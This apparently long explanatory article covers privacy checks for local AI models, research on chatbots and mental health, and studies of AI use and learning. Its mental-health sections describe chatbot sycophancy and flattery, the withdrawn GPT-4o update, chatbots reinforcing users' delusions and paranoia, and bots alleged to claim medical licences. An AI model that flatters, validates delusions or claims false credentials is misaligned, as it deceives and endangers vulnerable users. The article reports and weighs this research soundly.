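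For someone who fears a search of their device, such as a journalist at a border or a person living with an abusive partner, a local model with the usual settings can be worse than a cloud chatbot, because it saves a complete record on the device. A cloud chatbot's temporary mode leaves less there, but the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days, and the police can ask for it. Someone worried about both the device and the company's copy could use a local program that saves nothing, on an encrypted computer, and shut the computer down before travelling, although the list of installed programs would still show that they use AI.

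### Checks a user can make

Asking the model a question with the internet off, as described earlier, shows only that it can run locally. A user who wants more certainty can use a firewall to block the program's internet access except during downloads and updates.

Several other checks take a few minutes each:

- **Cloud models.** In Ollama, the command `ollama ls` lists the installed models, including any whose names end in `cloud`. Setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` and restarting the program turns off both cloud models and web search. Ollama's log should then include the line "Ollama cloud disabled: true".
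- **Open servers.** Cornelißen suggests testing from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection. The user opens `http://`, their home's public IP address and `:11434/api/tags` in a browser. If a list of models appears, strangers can reach the server. If nothing appears, it may still be open at a different port or address.
- **Strangers' models.** Nobody in the household should be surprised by a name in the model list. If an unfamiliar one appears on a server that was open, the safest course is to disconnect the machine, change any passwords stored on it and reinstall the system, since deleting the model may leave other changes behind.
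- **Updates.** Ollama should be at version 0.17.1 or later. In May 2026, NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off its automatic updates because the updater had unfixed flaws, so they may prefer to download new versions by hand.
- **Saved chats.** LM Studio keeps its chats in a folder called `.lmstudio/conversations` inside the user's home folder. Opening one of the files in a text editor shows exactly what a thief, a relative or a police officer could read. The user can then delete the files, turn on disk encryption and exclude the whole `.lmstudio` folder from online backups.

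## Does chatbot use harm mental health?

Chatbot use probably does little harm to most adults' mental health. In randomized trials lasting up to four weeks, using a general-purpose chatbot for a few minutes a day made little or no lasting difference to loneliness, anxiety or depression. Heavy users who want company tend to be lonelier, but lonely people are also more likely to seek company from a chatbot, and researchers have only partly worked out how much of the link is due to the chatbot. A small number of people have developed delusions or killed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot, and nobody knows how often the chatbot was a cause.

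### The MIT–OpenAI trial

In the best-known experiment, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

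In the later version of the paper, the assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever condition they were in.

That second result doesn't show that chatbots cause harm. Random assignment makes groups alike on average at the start, so any later difference between them comes from the treatment or from chance. But the researchers randomized the kind of conversation, and participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more.

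The March 2025 version gave a different impression. Its discussion opened by saying that participants were less lonely on average after the study, especially after using an engaging voice, and that long daily use "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes". "Reinforce" suggests that long use caused the harm, which the study's design couldn't establish. The study also couldn't show that chatbots reduced loneliness, because every group used one and loneliness might have fallen anyway.

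*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), a commentary in a medical journal, aims to correct press coverage that concentrated on the harms. Its main objection is that distress may lead to heavier chatbot use rather than result from it. It also points out that the effects were very small. The strongest in the table it examines, on how much people socialised, was about 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Participants used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes.

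One of the commentary's arguments fails because Fang and colleagues controlled for starting loneliness scores. Its example is a participant whose score improves from 32, the highest possible, to 22. According to the commentary, the analysis would link this person's heavy use to loneliness despite the improvement, because 22 is still fairly high. But the analysis would compare this person with others who also began near 32, so a final score of 22 would count in the chatbot's favour. The broader objection still holds, because a questionnaire at the start can't capture everything that leads people to use a chatbot more.

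The commentary also warns against treating the trial as proof of safety. The trial covered four weeks of use at five minutes a day, so it provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for three hours every night.

### What a warmer chatbot does

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger British experiment in which 2,028 adults talked to Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's personality by adding a set of numbers to the model's internal calculations. Its manner ranged from formal and distant to warm and joking, and at the warm end it claimed to have feelings and life experiences.

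In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session as the novelty wore off. Users of the warm versions still became more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

None of this changed their mental health. The difference in emotional health between users of the warm and distant versions was zero, and the margin of error rules out a difference larger than about 0.05 standard deviations, which is very small. Mood was slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but that benefit shrank over the month.

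About 23% of participants showed an early sign of dependence: they enjoyed the conversations less over time but were sadder to end them. Warm chatbots produced about 4 more cases per 100 users than distant ones. Warm chatbots used to discuss emotional topics produced about 9 more per 100 than distant chatbots used to discuss politics. The pattern is a trend in people's ratings, not a diagnosis, and the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

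The topic also made a small difference. After a month, people who talked about their feelings had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who talked about British politics. A comparison with 1,506 other people, who had only one conversation, suggests that talking about feelings did no harm and that talking about politics helped a little. That comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

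Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that commercial chatbots are getting steadily warmer. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3 on their warmth scale, which runs from −1 to 1, and attachment peaked at 0.5.

### Chatbots compared with games, diaries and strangers

Even if chatbots are harmless, they may do little to relieve loneliness. Two trials compared using a chatbot with other ways to spend the same few minutes.

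Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a bigger effect on their relationships. But the measure of that effect counted helpful and harmful changes alike, so this result isn't evidence of harm.

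The other trial, at the University of British Columbia (UBC), compared a chatbot with human company. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did, but was no better for loneliness.

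Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li, who led the study, suggests that the students who talked to Sam lacked the chance to give support as well as receive it. Students have plenty of people to text, though, and Dunn, the senior researcher, thinks AI companions might help more isolated people, such as the elderly.

Other research is more favourable. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, work by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with a person. That work looked mainly at how people felt around each session, and a chatbot can improve someone's mood for an evening without making them less lonely two weeks later.

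### Loneliness over a year

Trials are short, so researchers have also followed people's ordinary use over longer periods. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially at each survey. The broad definition of social use included asking for advice about life decisions.

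People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their social use also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Loneliness and social chatbot use therefore seem to reinforce each other.

But chatbot use predicted greater emotional isolation on only one of the two measures, which was a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, disconnected people went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict any loss of connection. A single question is a noisy measure, though it might also pick up a change that a broad scale is too slow to register. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

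Fewer than half of the participants (979 of 2,149) completed all four surveys, and all of them reported their own use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites a separate study by Yuan and colleagues that found a similar cycle among long-term users of AI companions.

### People who use AI companions

Studies of companion apps find a clearer link with low wellbeing, which could be because unhappy people seek out companions. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, romantic partners and fictional therapists.

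12% of these users gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Those who came mainly for companionship had wellbeing about half a standard deviation lower than the rest. The gap was wider among people who used the site intensively or told the chatbot a lot about themselves.

However, more intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. The intensity scale partly measures how much people value the chatbot, and users who took pride in their chatbot use or found it meaningful scored well on wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The association may simply reflect that people who enjoy a hobby tend to feel good.

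The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether using the site for companionship or being unhappy came first. People with fewer friends were more likely to use the site for companionship, and people with fewer friends are less happy whether or not they use a chatbot.

In *Living with AI Companions*, the same group (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Heavy users mostly remained heavy users, and those who did had lower wellbeing at the end, even allowing for how they felt at the start. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link between heavy use and lower wellbeing.

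The effect was small. On this study's figures, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average had in-person contact 0.17 standard deviations below average, and each standard deviation of contact went with about 0.14 of wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing

The researchers measured in-person contact, chatbot use and wellbeing in the same final survey, so less contact could have led to more chatbot use, or low mood could have led to both. Nearly two-thirds of the original users dropped out, and those who answered may differ from the rest.

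*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes a widely reported study in *Psychology & Marketing* that asked students to imagine using a chatbot. The study therefore doesn't directly show the trade-off it seems to find between better personal wellbeing and weaker offline ties. In one experiment, 167 students read a scenario about a chatbot with high or low emotional intelligence and then answered questions about how they would feel. In another, with 350 students, some watched a video and pictured the chatbot sitting beside them.

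The answers show what students expect from an emotionally skilled chatbot, not what happens to people who use one. The researchers also collected comments from Replika users, including one from someone who no longer had time to see friends, but people who post comments aren't a representative sample.

### How a chatbot can feed a delusion

Press reports and lawsuits describe severe cases in which people came to believe, over weeks of conversation, that they had made a world-changing discovery, that others were plotting against them, or that the chatbot was conscious and loved them. Some attempted or died by suicide.

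Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Technological folie à deux*, whose title borrows the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Two of the researchers treat patients in British mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis or mania.

The process starts with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Developers ask people to rate a model's replies, then train it to produce more of the kind that get high ratings. Because people like agreement, the model learns to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it flattered them excessively. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

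Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they suspect their colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot sympathises and suggests what the colleagues might be planning. The user becomes more certain and writes with more conviction. Each reply depends on the conversation so far, so every message that treats the plot as real makes the next reply more likely to do the same. A friend would probably object or end the conversation at some point, but a chatbot does neither. If the app has a memory feature, the belief can carry over into new conversations. Meanwhile, the user may talk less to the people who would question it.

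Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this idea by simulating 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a worried employee and the other a chatbot. Paranoia in either one raised paranoia in the other within ten exchanges. The result supports the idea that a chatbot drifts towards its user's beliefs, although the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Because both sides were language models, the simulation is weak evidence of how a real person would respond.

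The effect of chatbot memory on mental health is also uncertain. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot access to past conversations had no effect on wellbeing and hardly any on attachment. But the trial recruited from the general population, and memory might affect someone who is already losing touch with reality more.

It is hard to tell what a chatbot contributed in any one case. Psychosis and mania often begin without any chatbot, and mania makes many people talk and write far more than usual, so a very long conversation can be a symptom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition, and noted that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead to heavier use and that systematic studies are lacking. A chatbot could still worsen an illness it didn't start, much as alcohol can.

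### The lawsuits

The strongest claims that chatbots cause mental harm have come from families' lawsuits. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

More suits followed in 2026:

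- In May, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that its bots had claimed to be licensed medical professionals, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026).
- In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports that she blames the chatbot's design.
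- In July, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide, as Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, describes.
- In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

These are allegations, and the public accounts come largely from the plaintiffs' side. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle suits by several families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused those deaths.

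A jury's finding that a company was careless with one vulnerable teenager would matter a great deal to the family and to how companies design chatbots. But it wouldn't show how many of a billion users face a similar danger, which is what most readers want to know.

### How many users are in crisis?

The only large-scale estimates come from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 how many of its weekly users showed signs of serious distress. The last column applies its percentages to the 800 million weekly users it had at the time.

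| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

With today's 1.2 billion weekly users, the same rate would mean about 1.8 million people a week showing signs of suicidal planning or intent.

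These numbers show how many people in distress are talking to ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT caused the distress. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are mentally ill or suicidal.

About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, according to the US government's national health surveys. If each of them mentioned it to a chatbot in just one week of the year, about 0.1% of users would do so in an average week (5% ÷ 52). This rough estimate isn't strictly comparable with OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI counts only more explicit signs, and many people would never tell a chatbot, or would tell it repeatedly. But a rate of this size could occur even if the chatbot had no effect.

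Detection errors also matter because the signs are so rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, which is most of the figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI said that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

To find out whether ChatGPT worsens people's mental health, researchers would need a comparison. They could check whether the same users show fewer signs of crisis after OpenAI releases a less flattering model, or follow similar people who do and don't use chatbots over time. OpenAI has the data to try the first comparison, but it would have to tell a real improvement from a change in how readily users confide in the new model.

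By the same figures, a chatbot that responds well could also reach more than a million people a week at a dangerous moment. Many of them may have told nobody else.

### Chatbots built for therapy

The evidence is better for chatbots designed for treatment than for general-purpose ones. The best-known trial tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College trained on conversations written to follow established therapy methods. The team recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list.

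After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27. Anxiety and concerns about weight and eating improved too. Participants used Therabot for an average of about six hours in total, and staff watched the conversations so they could step in if someone was in danger.

Comparing Therabot with a waiting list can exaggerate its benefit. People who know they are getting a new treatment often improve because they expect to, and those told to wait may not. The trial doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist, or that it would be as safe without staff watching. Still, a difference of 3.5 points is large for four weeks of using a computer program, and it could matter to people who would wait months for an appointment or can't afford one.

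Across 14 randomized trials of generative AI chatbots for mental health, with 6,314 participants in total, the average benefit was smaller, at about 0.3 standard deviations, and the margin of error extended almost to zero.

Therabot's results don't carry over to ChatGPT or a Character.AI "therapist", which may agree with a user whom a therapist would challenge. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* (2026), Wright, of the American Psychological Association, told a panel that ordinary chatbots validate whatever a person is already doing, which feels good "but is not therapy". Wright also said that clinically validated chatbots didn't exist yet.

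The panel saw uses for ordinary chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini quickly pointed people to reliable sources of help, and a chatbot can help someone prepare for a difficult conversation. But the panel advised against relying on chatbots for diagnosis or in a crisis, because they don't recognise crises consistently.

### Who is most at risk

Clinicians worry most about teenagers, the group with the least evidence. The trials described above all recruited adults, so they don't show how chatbot use affects a 14-year-old. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

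Erickson-Schroth, chief medical officer of The Jed Foundation, a charity for young people's mental health, told the National Academy panel that chatbots' constant praise and one-sided attention appeal strongly to teenagers. They may also get less practice at difficult conversations with real people. The concern is reasonable and comes from someone with clinical experience, but nobody has yet tested it in a long trial.

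Among adults, the risk appears to be highest for people who have, or are developing, psychosis or mania. Dohnány and colleagues explain that people with psychosis tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence, so a chatbot's agreement may influence them too much. They also expect more risk for people with social anxiety, because a chatbot never rejects anyone, which makes it easier to avoid the social encounters that would help them recover. Isolated people are at risk partly because they have fewer friends to notice a change.

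How someone uses a chatbot probably matters as much as who they are. Asking for help with a spreadsheet is very unlikely to start a delusion. Long, private conversations about the user's feelings, or about a belief nobody else shares, are more worrying, especially late at night and at the expense of sleep. The National Academy panel's warning signs include changes in sleep or routine, withdrawal from other people, and talking about the chatbot as if it were a real friend.

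Anyone who is thinking about suicide should contact a person. In the United States, calling or texting 988 reaches a crisis counsellor at any hour, and in the UK and Ireland, Samaritans answers on 116 123.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT since the first lawsuits. In 2025 it added reminders to take a break during long sessions and began passing some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. It also introduced parental controls, which let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT and can alert them if the system detects signs of acute distress.

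In October 2025 OpenAI said it had taken advice from more than 170 clinicians and cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. OpenAI chose the tests, and clinicians who judged the replies agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time. Better scores may well mean safer replies, but they aren't evidence that fewer users came to harm.

Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. Such a ban depends on knowing users' ages, and teenagers can lie about theirs or move to another app.

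Changing a chatbot can distress people who depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested. The company brought it back for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users who grow dependent on them, cites a study that documented grief in a Reddit community for people with AI partners when one version of a model replaced another.

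The National Academy panel asked companies to do more, suggesting that they limit session length or clear the chatbot's memory every day so that a harmful idea has less time to develop. It also wanted them to stop chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals and to connect users with crisis services at the first sign of distress. Clearing the memory would annoy the many people who rely on it for harmless projects, and session limits could cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to that night.

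Users can do some of this themselves. If they start a new chat, the model no longer processes the earlier conversation, and turning off memory stops it from carrying a belief into the new one. Someone who has reached a startling conclusion with a chatbot's help can present the opposite case in a new chat, without saying which side they favour, and then ask a person they trust.

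## Does relying on AI weaken thinking and skill?

People who have AI do a task for them put less thought into it and usually learn less from it. People who ask AI to explain things seem to learn at least as much as people who work without it. It is much less certain that AI use weakens existing skills. The main evidence that it does comes from doctors using image-recognition software, not chatbots.

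Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. Someone who multiplies with a calculator has offloaded the arithmetic, but still has to decide what to multiply and whether the answer makes sense. A chatbot can take over those decisions too. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) explain that some researchers call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny.

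Evidence that people think less during a task doesn't show that they learn less from it or lose an ability they already had. Thinking less about a routine email may do no harm, but homework is meant to make students think, so skipping the thinking defeats its purpose.

### Less effort during the task

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who had more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many said they spent less effort gathering information and drafting, and more effort checking the AI's output and fitting it to their needs.

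The survey relies on what people remember and say about their own thinking, and it can't show that trusting the AI caused them to think less. Trust may also be sensible when the AI is good at the task and little depends on the result.

Experiments that assign some people to use AI and others to work without it give firmer evidence. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, found that people who wrote an argument with ChatGPT rated their own mental effort and attention lower than people who wrote without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI worked for just as long as the others, but the share of their time spent writing was about 5 percentage points lower, and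 the share spent reading and searching was about 4 points higher.

The best-known study of thinking during a task is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). It divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Over three sessions, it recorded the electrical activity of their brains using electroencephalography (EEG). The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals in different parts of the brain are linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from what they had written minutes earlier.

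Some of the participants switched conditions in a fourth session, which only 18 people attended. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote alone still showed weaker brain connectivity in some frequency bands, which the researchers saw as a lingering negative effect.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They also point out that the researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without explaining clearly how they corrected for chance findings. The study's paper gives conflicting accounts of which group quoted more accurately after the switch. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group seemed to show more engagement than the group without tools.

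Even a reliable difference in connectivity wouldn't show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone's brain, because it could reflect lower motivation or the difference between directing a chatbot and composing sentences. The researchers call their conclusions preliminary on the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website. The quoting result is easier to interpret but unsurprising, because people remember their own sentences better than someone else's. The search engine group could quote its essays as well as the group with no tools, so using a tool doesn't always make an essay harder to quote.

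### Do people learn less?

A chatbot can improve the work people hand in without teaching them anything. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a review of 69 studies for confusing performance with learning. The review set out to measure learning, but the large gain it reported, 0.7 standard deviations, was in academic performance. To measure learning, researchers have to test people without the AI.

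Contractor and Reyes combined 14 randomized trials that did this and compared students who had used AI with students who had not. The AI groups scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. A gain of that size would move an average student ahead of about 57% of students who worked without AI. It is nearly twice the typical effect of education programmes tested in randomized trials (0.10), but smaller than the effect of human tutoring (0.29).

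The true average may be lower. Every gain of 0.4 or more in the 14 trials came from a trial with fewer than 200 people. Small trials produce more extreme results by chance, and those that find nothing are less likely to be published. Only four of the trials analysed more than 500 students, and their results differ widely:

| Trial | Students | What the AI group used | Later score without AI, in standard deviations |
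|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, maths | 839 | Plain GPT-4 chatbot | −0.19 |
| | | GPT-4 tutor that withheld answers | −0.01 |
| Nigeria, English | 759 | Chatbot in teacher-guided sessions | +0.24 |
| Britain, Esperanto | 572 | ChatGPT, without guidance | +0.04 |
| | | ChatGPT, with brief written guidance | −0.12 |
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,423 | Gemini's Guided Learning feature, in half of weekly lessons | +0.26 |

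Both clear gains came from programmes in which teachers used the chatbot in their teaching. The Nigerian sessions took place after school, so some of the gain there may have come from extra teaching.

The pool also covers only students, not professionals or people recruited online, so it excludes two of the trials with the clearest losses, both described below.

Two other reviews add little certainty. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 10 studies of programming education and found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true effect could be a modest loss, nothing or a large gain. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) cites a review of 19 studies that found an average gain in academic performance but large differences between studies.

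The Turkish trial is the best-known evidence of harm. In the autumn of 2023, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms attended four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with their textbook and notes, some with a chatbot that worked like ChatGPT, and others with a version that used teachers' input to give hints instead of solutions.

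In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues report that students solved 48% more practice problems with the plain chatbot than students without AI, and 127% more with the tutor. On a later exam without AI, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. Combined with the effect in the table, this implies average scores of about 26% for the plain-chatbot group and 31% for students without AI. The tutor group scored about the same as students without AI, despite having solved more than twice as many practice problems.

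Other tutors have done better. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* reports that a tutor built for a university physics course produced substantial gains. That trial compared the tutor with an active class, which is a stronger comparison than students working alone.

Ordinary chatbots can also help. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students who could use ChatGPT or another chatbot scored 63.5% on a test taken straight after studying, against 56.3% for the others. On a second test a week later, without AI, they scored about 54% against 50%. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

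More students in the AI group also broke the rules of the first test. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers found no rule-breaking in the second test, so cheating there can't explain the later gain.

### Asking for answers or for explanations

In two further trials, people who had the AI do the work learned the least. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited American adults online to solve fraction problems. Some had a chatbot that already held the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems.

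In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems, while people who had worked alone solved 74%. The comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't solve a few basic problems, and weak participants in the AI group could use the chatbot to pass that check. In a second experiment, which tested everyone without AI first, the gap was smaller: the chatbot group solved 71% and the group working alone solved 77%.

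The gap was concentrated among people who said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers:

| How people used the chatbot | Share of AI group | Last problems solved | Last problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No chatbot available (comparison group) | – | 77% | 7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that answers on demand make people less willing to persist. That fits the higher skip rate in the first row, but people chose how to use the chatbot, and less motivated people may have chosen the easy way. The 89% in the third row suggests that this choice mattered, since those people also did better than the comparison group, which had no chatbot either. Participants earned the same whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to struggle.

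Fifteen minutes is also too short for anyone to forget how fractions work. More likely, those who copied answers missed the practice the others got, or lost interest when the chatbot was no longer available.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 professional programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%), and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The study came from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and so had no commercial reason to look for this result.

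Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
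| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are very small and self-selected, but scores average about 33% for the first three patterns and about 69% for the last three. The overall gap implies that programmers without AI scored around two-thirds, so those who used the assistant to understand the code did about as well as those without it.

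Contractor and Reyes found six trials that avoid self-selection by steering people towards a way of using AI. In four of them, students who had prompts, guidance or rules that kept them involved scored higher on later tests than students who used the same AI freely, mostly by 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations. In the other two, the steering made no clear difference. One of these was the British Esperanto trial, where written advice stopped some students from pasting questions into ChatGPT but didn't raise their exam scores. Written advice seems to work less well than an AI that withholds the answer or a task that requires notes.

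Contractor and Reyes also grouped their own students by how they used AI, and found that the gains lasted for those who sought explanations and faded for those who had ChatGPT write the essay. The second group had about six people (9% of roughly 70 AI users), so this result is weak evidence on its own.

The evidence for attempting a problem before asking AI, as teachers often advise, is weaker than the evidence for asking AI for explanations. In a Berlin trial in the same collection, students who had an AI tutor throughout a study session did 0.34 standard deviations better than students with only a textbook. Students who got the tutor after 10 minutes of reading did 0.13 better than the textbook group, a difference that could be due to chance. However, reading a text first isn't the same as trying to solve a problem. In the MIT study, people who had written three essays alone before switching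 to ChatGPT remembered more of their work than the habitual ChatGPT users, but only 18 people took part in that session.

Checking the output helps if people do it themselves. The programmers who asked the assistant to find their errors had the lowest quiz scores and took the longest. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and the gap between the groups with and without AI was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin expect an agent to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because its user doesn't even need to work out what to ask.

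People are poor judges of how much AI helps them learn. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students who weren't allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9 points. Explaining the idea or solving a similar problem without help is a better check than guessing how much AI helped.

### Nearly three years of homework

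The randomized trials show how AI affects students who spend a set time on a task, but at home students can use it to finish sooner. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for signs of this in a decade of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, covering 3.2 million interactions. ALEKS did not add AI tutoring of its own, so any change had to come from outside the platform.

The researchers compared word problems with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on the screen. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, but a graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot. If students were using AI to skip work, they should have sped up on word problems but not on graph problems.

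Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% for high school students and 9% for middle school students, with no detectable change among 10- and 11-year-olds, who probably have less unsupervised access to chatbots. In a related placement test, students also began answering word problems faster, but only when they were unsupervised.

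The students also seemed to know less. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same period. That would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 60% to about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because some students were using AI during the test.

This is the longest record of AI's effect on learning among the studies here, but the researchers never observed anyone using AI. The study times and test results come from different students, so the data can't show whether the students who rushed their homework were the ones who later failed. The supervised result comes from only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

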